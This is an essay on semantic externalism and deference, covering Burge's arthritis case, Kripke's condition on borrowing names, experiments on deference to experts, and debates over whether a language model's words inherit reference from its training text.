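- Some have nobody to defer to. There are no experts on tallness, but people talk about it without difficulty. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, the rest of us would still have been able to talk about quotation.
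- Some refuse. A person might think that experts are cogs in an unjust social machine, and that knowledge should come from something like a generalised Wikipedia where everyone is equal.

A person who distrusts experts still seems able to refer to arthritis. When she says that doctors are wrong about arthritis, she is disagreeing with them about the disease they treat.

Cappelen and Deutsch also deny that deference is enough for shared meaning. Suppose that Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, and Max decides to use "dog" to mean whatever Bob means by it. When Max says "I own a dog", he still hasn't said that he owns a cat, even if Bob knows more than Max does about both animals.

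### Does Burge's patient defer?

De Brabanter and Leclercq read the arthritis case as an example of semantic deference. The patient wants to use "arthritis" as his community does, so he admits his mistake instead of insisting on his own understanding of the word. Cappelen and Deutsch say that the word "deference" and its relatives don't appear in Burge's 1979 paper, and that the paper's argument doesn't need the idea. Burge stipulates that the word has a different meaning in the second community.

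They support this with a case that involves no experts. All Max knows about a man called Alfred is that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had been given the name and taken the job instead, everything could have seemed the same to Max, but he would have been thinking about the twin. Nobody needs to be an authority on Alfred for this to be true. His parents named him, but not because they were experts on anything.

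Burge doesn't say that the patient gives up his view because he always intended to follow the community. And since the patient could have died before the doctor replied, the content of his belief can't depend on his actually accepting a correction. This favours Cappelen and Deutsch, but not conclusively, because a patient who died before the reply may still have been disposed to accept it.

The patient has the same dispositions in both communities, so only the difference between the communities can explain why his beliefs differ in content. But his disposition to accept correction might explain why the community's usage affects his beliefs at all. The thought experiment varies the community's usage while keeping this disposition fixed, so we can't use it to determine whether he needs the disposition.

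Burge did use the word "deference" later, in the 1986 paper that contains the sofa case. There he describes a "vast, ragged network of interdependence, established by patterns of deference". These patterns lead back to the most competent speakers, roughly those who could persuade other competent speakers about how to use and explain a word. This passage seems to conflict with Cappelen and Deutsch's claim that Burge did not think deference was in any way relevant to shared content. But Burge is describing how a community arrives at its standards, and he doesn't say that each member must intend to follow them.

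Sally Haslanger holds a view of this kind. She thinks experts on joint disorders determine the content of her beliefs about arthritis, but that this "does not depend on my intention to defer". In her view, they would determine it even if she thought she knew perfectly well what arthritis was.

Jackman, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, points out that after the correction the patient would say he used to have a false belief about arthritis, not that he had a true belief about some other condition and has since changed the subject. An individualist who thinks the patient started out with a private concept therefore has to say that the patient is mistaken about what he believed a few minutes ago. This is good evidence that the patient had the community's concept all along. But it doesn't show that he had it because he was disposed to defer, since a pure externalist also thinks he had it.

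In *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* (1996), Jackman argues that outside factors are relevant to what we mean because we implicitly take them to be. This view has the advantage of explaining why a community should have any authority over what an individual's words mean.

Greenberg (2010) argues in *Thoughts Without Masters* that people can have thoughts involving concepts that nobody fully grasps. In those cases no one has a better understanding to defer to, which is a reason to doubt that deference is the general explanation. He thinks responsibility to a standard is what matters, and that a person can be responsible to a standard they are unable to meet.

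### Speakers who refuse to follow anyone

Cappelen and Deutsch also reject Kripke's condition. They imagine a character, loosely based on Noam Chomsky, who thinks the idea of reference is incoherent and writes books saying so. When he learns a new word, he never forms an intention to use it with the same reference as anyone else. In another version, he also denies that languages exist, so he never intends to follow his linguistic community either. But his words seem to have their usual meanings, even in his books.

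Kripke's defenders can answer that people often have intentions they would misdescribe, just as a philosopher who argues that there are no beliefs still has beliefs. The fictional Chomsky presumably wants to use his colleague's name for a new student and wants the colleague to understand him, and this may be all the intention Kripke needs. Sainsbury and Tye's remark about over-intellectualising suggests that they would agree. But the intention may then become so slight that every ordinary use of a word counts as deferential, in which case the condition would be true but would explain little about why words mean what they do.

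Alfred the Anarchist is a harder case for Kripke's condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Alfred complains about noise at night, and his neighbour explains that they have a newborn called Alpha who often wakes up. Alfred has read Kripke and understands the condition, but he has trained himself not to have this intention because he thinks his words mean what he wants them to mean. Then he says, "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much." It seems clear that he is still talking about the baby.

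One might reply that Alfred defers in his behaviour, whatever he says about himself. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that nobody has said which behaviour counts as deferring, and that if somebody did, we could stipulate that Alfred refuses to behave that way.

If we stipulate this, it isn't obvious that Alfred is still using the name as his neighbour does. Suppose that he misheard, and that Alpha is the neighbour's dog. If he says "Oh, then I wish the baby wouldn't scream so much", he is letting the neighbour decide whom the name belongs to. If he says that he'll go on calling the baby "Alpha" because he means what he wants to mean, he seems to have given her a name of his own, much as someone might name an aardvark "Napoleon". The example also makes reference easy for Alfred, because he can pick out the baby without the name, as the one who keeps him awake. It would be a better test if he knew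 nothing about the bearer except the name, as is true of many people who use "Peano".

Alfred's case shows that a speaker can reject the idea of deference and still refer, but not that a speaker can refer while being indifferent to how everyone else uses the word.

### How a name changes its bearer

Kripke introduced his condition partly because names sometimes change what they refer to. Gareth Evans had raised the case of "Madagascar", originally a native name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island, and other Europeans followed him. A causal chain leads from our use of the name back to the mainland, but we refer to the island, so reference must require more than a causal chain.

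Kripke suggested that a present intention to refer to the island overrides the link to native usage. Sainsbury and Tye likewise think that a change of reference corresponds to a failure of the intention to preserve it. Probably the best argument for a deferential intention is that it would explain both why reference usually stays the same and why it sometimes changes.

Cappelen and Deutsch reply that even if a new intention can break a chain, it doesn't follow that every link needs an intention to keep the old reference. A speaker may refer to Napoleon simply because she hasn't decided to use his name for something else. They also think "Madagascar" is a bad example for Kripke, because Marco Polo thought he was following native usage and got it wrong, so he intended to keep the reference and it changed anyway.

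Kripke's later work on speaker reference makes the Madagascar case more puzzling. In his example, two people mistake Smith for Jones and want to talk about the man they see, but their word "Jones" still refers to Jones. Kripke therefore has to explain why an intention to talk about the island changed what "Madagascar" refers to, when their intention didn't change what "Jones" refers to. Cappelen and Deutsch suggest that many people's intentions may have to accumulate over time to change a name's reference. They add that a theory of this kind wouldn't need each speaker to keep intending to defer.

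The requirement "don't change the reference" is weaker than "intend to keep it". People may seldom meet the first without meeting the second, since nearly everyone who picks up a name wants others to understand it. A parrot that has learned to say "Napoleon" meets only the first. It has no intention to rename anything, and a causal chain connects its squawk to the emperor. If the squawk doesn't refer to him, then using a name to refer must take more than a causal chain and no intention to change the reference.

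Cappelen and Deutsch don't list what else it takes. They borrow Timothy Williamson's idea that many different events are usually part of the history of one society, table or word because of the complex causal relations between them, and rarely because of a feature they all share. They accept that speakers' intentions play some part in these relations, but like Kripke they doubt that anyone can state necessary and sufficient conditions for reference. They may be right, but this means pure externalism gives little help in deciding doubtful cases, such as the parrot or a language model.

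### Do people defer to experts in practice?

If non-experts let experts settle what a word applies to, they should change how they classify things when experts tell them to. Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, tested this on psychology students at the Open University in Britain, using genetically modified food as the example. The students imagined buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and then learning from the packaging that it had been genetically modified. The food looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal. The students then said whether it was, for example, a salmon.

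In the first study, 68 students answered without hearing anyone else's opinion. When the food had merely been purified or "genetically modified", 96.7% of the answers were yes. When half of its genetic material came from other species, 55% were yes, and when nearly all of it did, about 42% were. Students disagreed about these last two cases, so an expert's opinion could change many answers.

In the second study, 90 students also read that most biologists said the food was, or was not, a salmon. In the third, 62 students read the same descriptions with "shoppers" in place of "biologists". The table gives the percentage of answers that were yes.

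| What had happened to the food | Biologists said yes | Biologists said no | Shoppers said yes | Shoppers said no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetically modified | 87.5 | 24.4 | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Half its genes from the same broad group (for a salmon, other fish) | 85.8 | 23.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| Half its genes from outside that group | 62.9 | 27.3 | 44.3 | 31.2 |

For food that was simply "genetically modified", the biologists' verdict moved the share of yes answers by 63 percentage points and the shoppers' by 23. The shoppers had no special knowledge of genetics, so their effect is a rough measure of how far people go along with any majority. Subtracting it leaves about 40 points for the biologists' expertise in the first row of the table, 36 in the second and 22 in the third, an average of about 33.

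So people do defer to experts, but only to a limited extent. Participants deferred more readily when the experts agreed with what the participants would probably have said anyway. One student wrote that it was fine for biologists to say that something was a fruit, but not to say that it wasn't. Another wrote that biologists don't get to define the apples people eat, and that what counts is whether ordinary people think something looks and tastes like an apple. Braisby (2003), in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds*, repeated the design with chemical substances and again found limited deference to experts and some deference to non-experts.

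These results raise a problem for the view that people must defer to experts to share a word with them. About a quarter of the answers contradicted biologists who said that a genetically modified salmon wasn't a salmon, and it would be strange to conclude that the students who gave those answers weren't using the English word "salmon". The student who wrote about apples may still have been deferring to ordinary usage rather than to experts, and De Brabanter and Leclercq would say that she treats "apple" like "game".

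Work by Tobia, Newman and Knobe suggests why deference might be partial. They found that people use two opposing sets of criteria to classify natural kinds, one based on a thing's deeper causal properties and the other on its more superficial features. This held in Twin Earth cases and in a case involving genetically modified organisms. A biologist has authority about genes but not about how a salmon tastes, so someone who uses both sets of criteria has a reason to defer to the biologist only partly.

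The experiments can't show whether the deference was semantic. A student who changes her answer may be letting biologists decide what "salmon" means, or she may assume that they know something about this fish that she doesn't. The experiments also tested only natural kind terms, whereas many of Burge's examples are words such as "contract" and "sofa". *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* describes a plan to ask people about "summer" and "contract" and see whether they revise their statements after getting new information, but it gives no results.

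### Deference and power

Putnam's examples suggest that people defer to those who know more, but Engelhardt argues that they sometimes defer to those who have more power. In 1893, for example, the United States Supreme Court accepted that botanists classify tomatoes as fruits, but ruled that they were vegetables for the purpose of import taxes. In the European Union, the legal term "fruit" includes carrots.

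Engelhardt imagines that dozens of legal scholars had understood the issue far better than the judges and had argued publicly that tomatoes should count as fruits. He also imagines that the judges had taken bribes and that their reasoning had convinced nobody. Customs officers would still have had to tax tomatoes as vegetables. The legal meaning follows the Court's ruling because the Court has the authority to decide and other officials have the power to enforce its decisions.

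This also suggests an answer to Cappelen and Deutsch's question about who the experts are. Engelhardt proposes that a group receives semantic deference for a word if the community has a norm under which its members may appropriately correct everyone else's use of the word. We can identify such a group without first knowing which uses are correct. The group is doctors for "arthritis", because a patient ought to accept a doctor's correction whether or not he does, and judges for "fruit" as a legal term.

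Engelhardt then applies the proposal to social hierarchies. He points to mansplaining, where a man explains something to a woman as though he knew more about it than she does, and to white people who explain racism to people who have experienced it. He thinks these habits show that sexist and racist norms make it appropriate for dominant groups to correct others about nearly any word. On his account, semantic deference for nearly all words therefore goes to those groups.

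This conclusion seems too strong. In one of Engelhardt's examples, men who are not gynaecologists correct female gynaecologists on the words "vulva" and "vagina". A norm may encourage such men to speak up, but the gynaecologists have no reason to accept the correction, and a man's confident misuse of the words doesn't change their meaning. The tomato case is different because the law gives the Court authority over the word and officials act on its rulings. Engelhardt's argument is more convincing where a dominant group has comparable control over how other people use a word, for example through legislation.

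## Do a language model's words inherit their reference from its training text?

Mandelkern and Linzen think "apple" in a language model's output may refer to apples because of where the model got the word. People used "apple" to refer to apples long before anyone collected their sentences as training text, and that history may give the model's word its reference even if the model has no access to it. They think this history is overlooked in the argument that the model's word can't refer to apples. That argument starts from the fact that a model trained only on text has never tasted an apple, can't sort apples from oranges, and has encountered only patterns of words, which don't determine what the words stand for.

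This claim is about what the model's words refer to, not what the model could learn. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn from text alone how words relate to the world. Even if they are right, a word can refer to something its user could never identify.

### Luke, Izzy and the history of a name

Luke, the logic student who texts that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, knows of Peano only from a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Gödel proved this, not Peano. Luke's message is still about Peano, so it is false. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

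Luke has some trivial beliefs about Peano, such as that people call him "Peano", so perhaps he can think of Peano as the man whose contemporaries called him that. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, reply that Luke could be wrong even about this and still use "Peano" to refer to Peano. For example, Peano and Gödel might both have gone by "Georg Kreisel" during their lives, and later generations might have given them the names we know.

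The ants that trace the same sentence in the sand belong to no community that uses the name, whereas Luke joined one by reading the article. Mandelkern and Linzen then imagine a model that learned from the same sentence and prints that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Their argument has three steps:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has no experience of him, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantive belief about him, which is false.
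2. It refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. So if a language model belongs to that community, its "Peano" refers to Peano too, and its lack of knowledge and experience doesn't matter.

Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is conditional on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community. They think they have shown that the argument about patterns of words fails and that membership is the central question, but they write that "we don't have decisive considerations one way or another" on it. They think appearances suggest that a model does belong, because chatbots use language and respond to people in fairly ordinary ways. They also consider the suggestion that members must draw the usual inferences from a word, such as that an elm is a tree, and reply that models are best at learning connections between words. They add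 that even if a model doesn't belong, its words might refer for some other reason.

Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), David Chalmers reaches a similar verdict about imaginary thinkers who have no senses but can exchange language with others. He holds that their linguistic community gives their thoughts the causal connection to the environment that reference requires, and that the same may be true of language models.

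Luke and Izzy show that someone can refer to a thing without knowing much about it or having any contact with it. But they are both people. Luke understood the sentence he read and took it to be about somebody, and Izzy wants to get out. An ant that walks across the article doesn't join the linguistic community, so joining must take more than exposure to the words. We can't tell from these examples what else is needed, because Luke and Izzy have everything a person could need except information about Peano and, in Izzy's case, ordinary experience.

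### Weak Deference

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye try to state the principle behind the argument. According to this principle, which they call Weak Deference, someone's use of an expression has its conventional meaning if they picked the expression up by interacting with a linguistic community that has historically used it with that extension. The word "deference" is a little misleading here, since the principle requires only that the person picked up the expression in this way, not that they have any attitude towards anyone.

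As stated, Weak Deference is too broad. The man who names his aardvark "Napoleon" also picked the name up from people who use it for the emperor, so the principle implies that he refers to the emperor whenever he calls his pet. If teaching a parrot to say "Napoleon" counts as interacting with the parrot, then it refers to the emperor too. Mandelkern and Linzen can avoid these results, because their own wording requires the speaker to be part of the community. But then the principle applies to a language model only if the model is part of the community, and Millière and Buckner warn that the conditions for membership "should not be trivialized".

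Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a word's history often leads back to more than one thing. "Bat" has one history involving flying mammals and another involving sports equipment. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, so it seems that her intention, rather than her audience's most sensible interpretation, determines which kind of bat she was talking about. They argue that a model has no such intention and gives the letters "bat" the same numerical code in both senses.

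But the numerical code is only the starting point of the model's processing. Later stages adjust it to fit the surrounding words, so "bat" affects what the model prints differently in a passage about mammals than in one about cricket. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model answers that a bat can, the answer depends on what people have written about the animal, which seems a good reason to trace the word back to the animal and not to the equipment. If a model printed "A bat is stuck in the window" without any context, there might be no fact about which kind of bat the sentence concerned. But the indeterminacy of some sentences wouldn't make all of the model's sentences meaningless.

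Other critics accept that models inherit something from their training text but think it falls short of what we want from reference. Millière and Buckner note that some theories of content also require a standard of correctness set by how the world is. On those theories, a model would need to have acquired functions that concern the world, and a causal link to human usage might not be enough. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) says that the appeal to history "risks making reference look too thin", because it doesn't explain what inside a model allows inherited reference to guide the model's behaviour. We need that explanation if we want to know what a model is doing when it uses a name, but its absence is less of a problem for a claim about word reference. Luke's word refers to Peano and not to Gödel, and that fact doesn't guide much of Luke's behaviour either.

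### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference, even for human speakers. He calls the view that it does "naïve externalism". He accepts that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse this view, but thinks their optimism about language models depends on it.

Ostertag's argument uses a theory of explanation on which every "why" question asks why one thing happened *rather than* another. A good answer must cite a difference-maker, meaning a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the alternative. His example is paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. Suppose John had untreated syphilis and developed paresis, while José and Maryan never had syphilis and didn't develop paresis. John's syphilis explains why he developed paresis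 and they didn't. It doesn't explain why he developed paresis and another untreated patient didn't, because both of them had syphilis.

Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" refers to H2O on Earth because H2O is the stuff in the word's history there. Ostertag agrees that this explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, provided there is no XYZ nearby. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Water contains oxygen, so oxygen has been present whenever people have encountered water and called it "water", and it is therefore in the word's history too. Adding that someone once named the substance doesn't help, because oxygen was also present at the naming.

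Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could supply the difference. Chemists use "water" in the presence of H2O, but they also use it in the presence of oxygen. Nor do they use the word only for pure samples of H2O, since a thirsty chemist will ask for a glass of water without expecting it to be pure. If other people defer only to what chemists say in scientific communication, a naïve externalist would have to explain how ordinary speakers single out that part of chemists' usage without having any beliefs about it. Usage also varies within science. The philosopher of chemistry Michael Weisberg points out that a chemist who needs a warm water bath to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept ordinary water, but the same request means something more exact in a study that is sensitive to isotopes.

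One could reply that a plain "why" question needs no contrast, and that nobody expects its answer to rule out every alternative. Ostertag answers that "because the word traces back to H2O" isn't much of an explanation once everyone knows that the word also traces back to oxygen. This seems right, but he looks mainly at when people use "water" and gives little weight to when they refuse to. The air in a dry room is about one-fifth oxygen, and nobody calls it water. People have always withheld the word from things that contain oxygen but no H2O. The community's use of the word therefore distinguishes H2O from oxygen, and an individual speaker doesn't need to know that it does. Mandelkern and Linzen can allow the community to have the ability to tell things apart, because they deny only that the individual needs it.

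This reply doesn't solve every version of the problem, which is older than the debate about language models. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, discusses a cat called Nana. The person who named her was looking at her, but also at a part of her and at one brief stage of her life. Everyone who meets Nana meets one of these stages, so refusals to use the name can't show that it refers to the whole cat. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny suggested that the person who gives a name must think of its bearer as, for example, an animal. That brings thought back into a theory that was meant to explain reference by causes. Jutronić examines several attempts to avoid this and finds that none of the purely causal ones works.

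Jutronić places the problem in what she calls reference grounding, the way a word first becomes attached to something. Reference borrowing is how other people then acquire the word. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains that, on the causal theory, borrowers needn't remember whom they got a word from, as long as the right historical links exist. The name-giver may have had to think of Nana as an animal, but a stranger who overhears the name doesn't have to.

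A model trained on text borrows the reference of its words. Whatever makes "water" refer to water and not to oxygen had already done so before anyone trained a language model. Ostertag's objection refutes the claim that history alone explains how words come to refer, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't need that claim. They need only say that the community's word refers somehow and that a model can take over its reference. They also say that a word's history can "largely" determine its reference, which is weaker than naïve externalism.

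But Ostertag's method also raises a problem for borrowing. A parrot's "Napoleon" has the same kind of history as Luke's, so history can't explain why only Luke's refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen would answer that Luke is a member of the community, and Kripke would add that Luke intends to use the name as others do. Both answers require something besides the history. Ostertag is closer to Mandelkern and Linzen than his criticism suggests, because he accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference. He doubts that either condition holds, whereas Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model's words can refer without the intentions.

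### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism more thoroughly. As internalists, they treat a word as an instruction to systems in the mind. In their view, people can communicate because their individual languages overlap, not because they share words with causal links to the world.

They do share Mandelkern and Linzen's wish to call a model's mistakes false. If a model's biography of Peano says he taught in Bologna, they don't want the falsity of that claim to depend on how each reader interprets the name, because that would make readers too responsible for whether it is true.

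Baggio and Murphy begin by limiting the scope of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, whose examples are names and natural kind terms. They ask what "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" could trace back to, and think the answer is concepts, not things in the world. They also ask where a language model is, such that "here" could refer to its location, and who "us" could be. The point about "here" is a good one, because a model can run on many computers at once, while Izzy's "here" is his chamber. Words like "democracy" are less of a problem for a social externalist, because Burge's argument covers "contract" and "sofa" and relies on the community's standards for applying a word, not on a first encounter with an object. A model could perhaps inherit those standards too.

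Baggio and Murphy also object that models don't process words. GPT-4's software split "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and Baggio and Murphy doubt that such pieces have the right kind of history. But Luke's phone also turned his message into numbers and sent them through a network regardless of word boundaries, and the message still referred to Peano when it arrived. How a machine processes a word doesn't seem to matter to its reference, as long as the word that comes out depends in the right way on the words that went in. The right way is harder to specify for a model, because a model composes new sentences while a phone reproduces a message exactly.

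Baggio and Murphy's most interesting example is a model that is trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, yet becomes as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it is fairly obvious that this would have no philosophical significance. An externalist can agree, because no one has ever used the ants' "Peano" to refer to anybody, so the ant-trained model has no reference to inherit. Mandelkern and Linzen's view implies that this model's "Peano" refers to nobody, while the Wikipedia-trained model's "Peano" may refer to Peano. The example is a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen only if the two models must be alike in whether their "Peano" refers, which externalists deny.

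Luke's message is harder for the internalist to explain. Baggio and Murphy agree that it is false, but say it is false according to our internal models of the world. If Luke's own internal model determined what he said, his message should be about Gödel, since his only substantive belief fits Gödel. If the reader's internal model determines it, a reader could make the ants' trail a false statement about Peano too. Baggio and Murphy reply that we suspect an intention behind Luke's message and not behind the trail. But even if we mistook Luke's message for the work of a computer virus, and so suspected no intention, he would still have said something about Peano.

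Baggio and Murphy go on to say, following P. F. Strawson, that only people refer, and words don't. One of their reasons involves an event in which John and James hunt each other. We may say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. No single event can be both skilful and unskilful, so they doubt that the sentences describe an event in the outside world. An externalist could answer that there were two chases, one by each man. And if words never refer, Luke's words don't refer either, so the argument doesn't show that a model's words are worse off than his. Baggio and Murphy think models lack the mind and intentions that allow Luke himself to refer, but that is a claim about speaker reference, which Mandelkern and Linzen set aside.

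Baggio and Murphy take a more threatening argument from Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja (2013). Even if the reference of "water" depends on the liquid in the rivers, something must make "water" a word that works this way. Cohnitz and Haukioja think the speaker's own mental state does so, a position called meta-internalism. If they are right, a model without mental states has nothing to make externalism true of its words, whatever the words' history. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that the community's attitudes are enough, and that a borrower takes over the way a word works along with its reference. Meta-internalists would deny this. The disagreement resembles the one about whether Burge's patient needs a disposition to defer, and Luke's case can't settle it because Luke has a mind.

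Baggio and Murphy propose "aboutness" in place of reference. They hold that a model's summary of physics papers is about electrons because it has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it. They think this may let us assess the summary as true or false without saying that the model refers to electrons. They also suggest that the character a model plays in conversation, rather than the model itself, may count as a member of the community, if anything does. The proposal gives Mandelkern and Linzen much of what they wanted, because the human community's use of "electron" still determines what the summary is about.

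### The arthritis case with two models

Burge's thought experiment requires two people who are alike except for their community. Language models are easier to duplicate than people. If two developers start with the same random parameters and train on the same text in the same order, they should end up with the same model, apart from any small differences caused by rounding.

Suppose one developer lives in our community and another lives in Burge's second community, where "arthritis" has a wider use. Each trains a model on a large amount of local writing.

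The two texts will differ, since ours will include dictionaries that define arthritis as a disease of the joints and theirs will include medical articles on arthritis in the thigh. Whenever their text continues "She has arthritis in her" with "thigh", training makes that continuation more probable in their model. The two models will therefore have different parameters and will probably give different answers to a user who asks whether arthritis can occur in the thigh. An individualist can accept this result, because if the models' words differ in content, the internal difference between the models could explain why.

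Burge's patient avoided this problem because he had missed the definition, which is easy for a person to do. A language model's training text usually contains dictionaries, encyclopedias and medical articles, so the developers can produce identical models only if the difference between the communities does not appear in the text.

Both developers could arrange this by filtering. They would remove every definition, every medical article and every passage about where arthritis can or can't occur, and keep remarks about stiff fingers, aching wrists and fathers who had arthritis. They would also have to match how often the word appears, since the second community uses it for more ailments. With enough care, or by stipulation, the remaining texts could be identical.

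Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a community that speaks English\*, which has the same syntax as English but a wildly different interpretation. They think a model trained on its writing would plausibly end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English. Dictionaries don't need to be filtered out of the training text, because the words in the definitions have different meanings too. But this case changes far more of the language than Burge's, which changes the use of one word and leaves most of the rest alone. For "Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints" to be true in the second community, "joint" must apply to more than joints. If the shared text also says that the thigh is not a joint, some other word must change as well.

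The imaginary Twin Earth models of 1750 could share a training text without any filtering, because nobody could yet have written anything that distinguished H2O from XYZ. Burge's case involves a difference in usage, which is harder to keep out of the training text because text records usage. Identical models are therefore harder to construct for Burge's case than for Putnam's.

Suppose the filtering works, and both models get the same prompt, make the same random choices and print "Arthritis can spread to the thigh." If each model belongs to the community it learned from, and Mandelkern and Linzen are right about what follows, the sentence is false when our model prints it and true when theirs does. As with the Twin Earth models, no one could detect the difference by examining the parameters or testing what the models print. What a model's words refer to would therefore depend on where its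 training text came from as well as on the program it runs.

Suppose our developer sends a copy of the model to the second community. The copy and the local model are the same set of numbers, and people there read both models' outputs in the same way. But if training text determines reference, "arthritis" has a narrower extension in the copy's output than in the local model's, at least at first. Someone who finds this hard to believe might conclude that reference depends on the people who now use the model, not on the people who wrote its training text. On either view, the program alone doesn't determine reference.

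The case illustrates what externalism implies about models, but it doesn't prove that externalism is true of them. Burge could start from a claim most people find natural, that his patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. We have no equally natural claim to start from with a model. An individualist can accept the whole story and still say that the two printed sentences have the same content, or that neither has any. Even if the words differ in reference, it doesn't follow that the models have different beliefs, or any beliefs.

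The definition of "arthritis" was in a typical model's training text, so the model isn't much like Burge's patient with that word. It is more like him, and like Luke, with rare words. A surname might occur only once in the training text, in a false sentence. Two communities could use this surname for different people and yet have texts that contain the same single sentence about its bearer. If the name refers to anyone when a model prints it, almost nothing inside the model could determine whom.

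## Can training take the place of an intention to defer?

If Kripke was right that borrowing a name requires an intention to keep its reference, and if language models have no intentions, then a model can't borrow the reference of "Peano", however many sentences about Peano it was trained on. Putnam's account doesn't obviously avoid this problem. Millière and Buckner point out that Putnam also assumed certain intentions, such as the intention to use a word for the same kind of stuff that other people refer to with it.

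Koch thinks that training can do for a model what an intention to defer does for a person. He assumes that models have no mental states, which he says only makes his task harder. Like Mandelkern and Linzen, he asks about word reference, and he leaves open whether models also have speaker reference. He is replying to Mallory, who argued that even if a causal chain links a bot's output to its training text, the bot doesn't secure that chain by intentionally repeating anything.

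### Which intention, and when?

Kripke's condition might apply only when a speaker learns a name, or every time she uses it. It might require a positive intention to follow other people's use, or only that she doesn't intend to depart from it. A positive intention could be about a particular person, or just about whoever the others are talking about.

Koch thinks that requiring an intention about a particular person is too demanding at any stage. Luke has no idea who Peano was, and the point of Kripke's theory was that he doesn't need to know. For later uses of a name, even a general intention to follow others seems too demanding, because people use names more or less automatically. Someone who mentions Barack Obama probably intends to tell you something about him, but she doesn't also intend, each time, to use his name as her sources did. Koch concludes that for these later uses it is enough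 if she hasn't decided to use the name differently.

Koch thinks more is needed when a speaker first learns a name. Starting to make the same sound as other speakers isn't enough to join their chain, so something has to connect her future use of the name with their past use. Koch thinks that in people, a general intention to use the name as others do plausibly makes this connection.

Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, hold that certain intentions must be present whenever something determines reference. Koch reports their objection that if these intentions were required only when a speaker learns a name, it seems that once she had agreed to follow others, she could never give the name a new reference, even if she wanted to. He replies that a later decision to use the name differently does change its reference, but that keeping the old reference doesn't take a new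 decision each time. This seems right, just as a tenant who is free to move out doesn't have to decide every morning to stay.

Green responds to Koch in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* and thinks Koch has overlooked the most plausible option, which is to require an intention, explicit or implicit, whenever someone uses a name. Koch rejects the demand for an explicit intention at every use, but most intentions, including those behind walking and eating, are implicit. Suppose we ask a woman who has mentioned Obama several times whether she meant to refer to anyone, and she says she had no such intention. We would begin to doubt that she had been talking about the former president, although she meets Koch's condition for later uses.

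In his reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch says that Green doesn't seem to disagree with him about intentions, so he never discusses this example. The example isn't decisive, because Alfred the Anarchist also disowned the relevant intention and still seemed to be talking about the baby. Green could say that such people have an implicit intention and describe themselves wrongly, but then their denials aren't evidence about whether reference would fail without such an intention.

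Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, also drops the requirement that a speaker intend to defer when she learns a name. He describes borrowing a name as a largely unconscious process that begins when we hear a competent speaker use it, and he leaves the details to psycholinguists. Someone who borrows the name "Aristotle" acquires an ability to use it. Her later uses refer to Aristotle because they come from this ability, which traces back through other speakers to the people who named him. Devitt writes that "use of a language does not require any thoughts about that language," so she doesn't need to defer to whoever she got the name from, or even know that she borrowed it.

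If Devitt is right, models can't be excluded from referring just because they lack an intention to defer. But they may still lack what he requires instead. He is describing people who use names to express thoughts, and he holds that the reference of the thoughts comes before the reference of the names. If a model has no thoughts, it might have nothing for a name to express.

### Design in place of intention

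Models acquire their names during training, so Koch looks there for a connection between past and future use. He says that developers build models to "apply words in just the same way" as people do in the training text. Kripke introduced his condition to exclude people like the man who calls his aardvark "Napoleon". We can exclude such cases by requiring an intention or by building a system in which they don't arise, and Koch thinks developers have done the latter. He grants that they could have trained a model to depart from human usage instead.

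Green doubts that models apply words exactly as people do. A model builds vectors, or lists of numbers, from statistics about where pieces of words occur, and this doesn't appear to be how people learn to speak. Models and people also do different things with the same words. A sentence in the training text might record someone describing a beach ball in front of them as red, which a model without senses can't do. Other sentences might record apologies and warnings.

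Koch answers that he was comparing what people and models do with names, not the mechanisms behind it. He also doesn't see why a model must be able to do everything people do with language. We would accept that a person who couldn't apologise or give warnings could still refer to Obama. He adds that people need an intention because they are free agents who can choose whether to continue a practice. On his view, models aren't free agents, so their design can determine whether they continue it.

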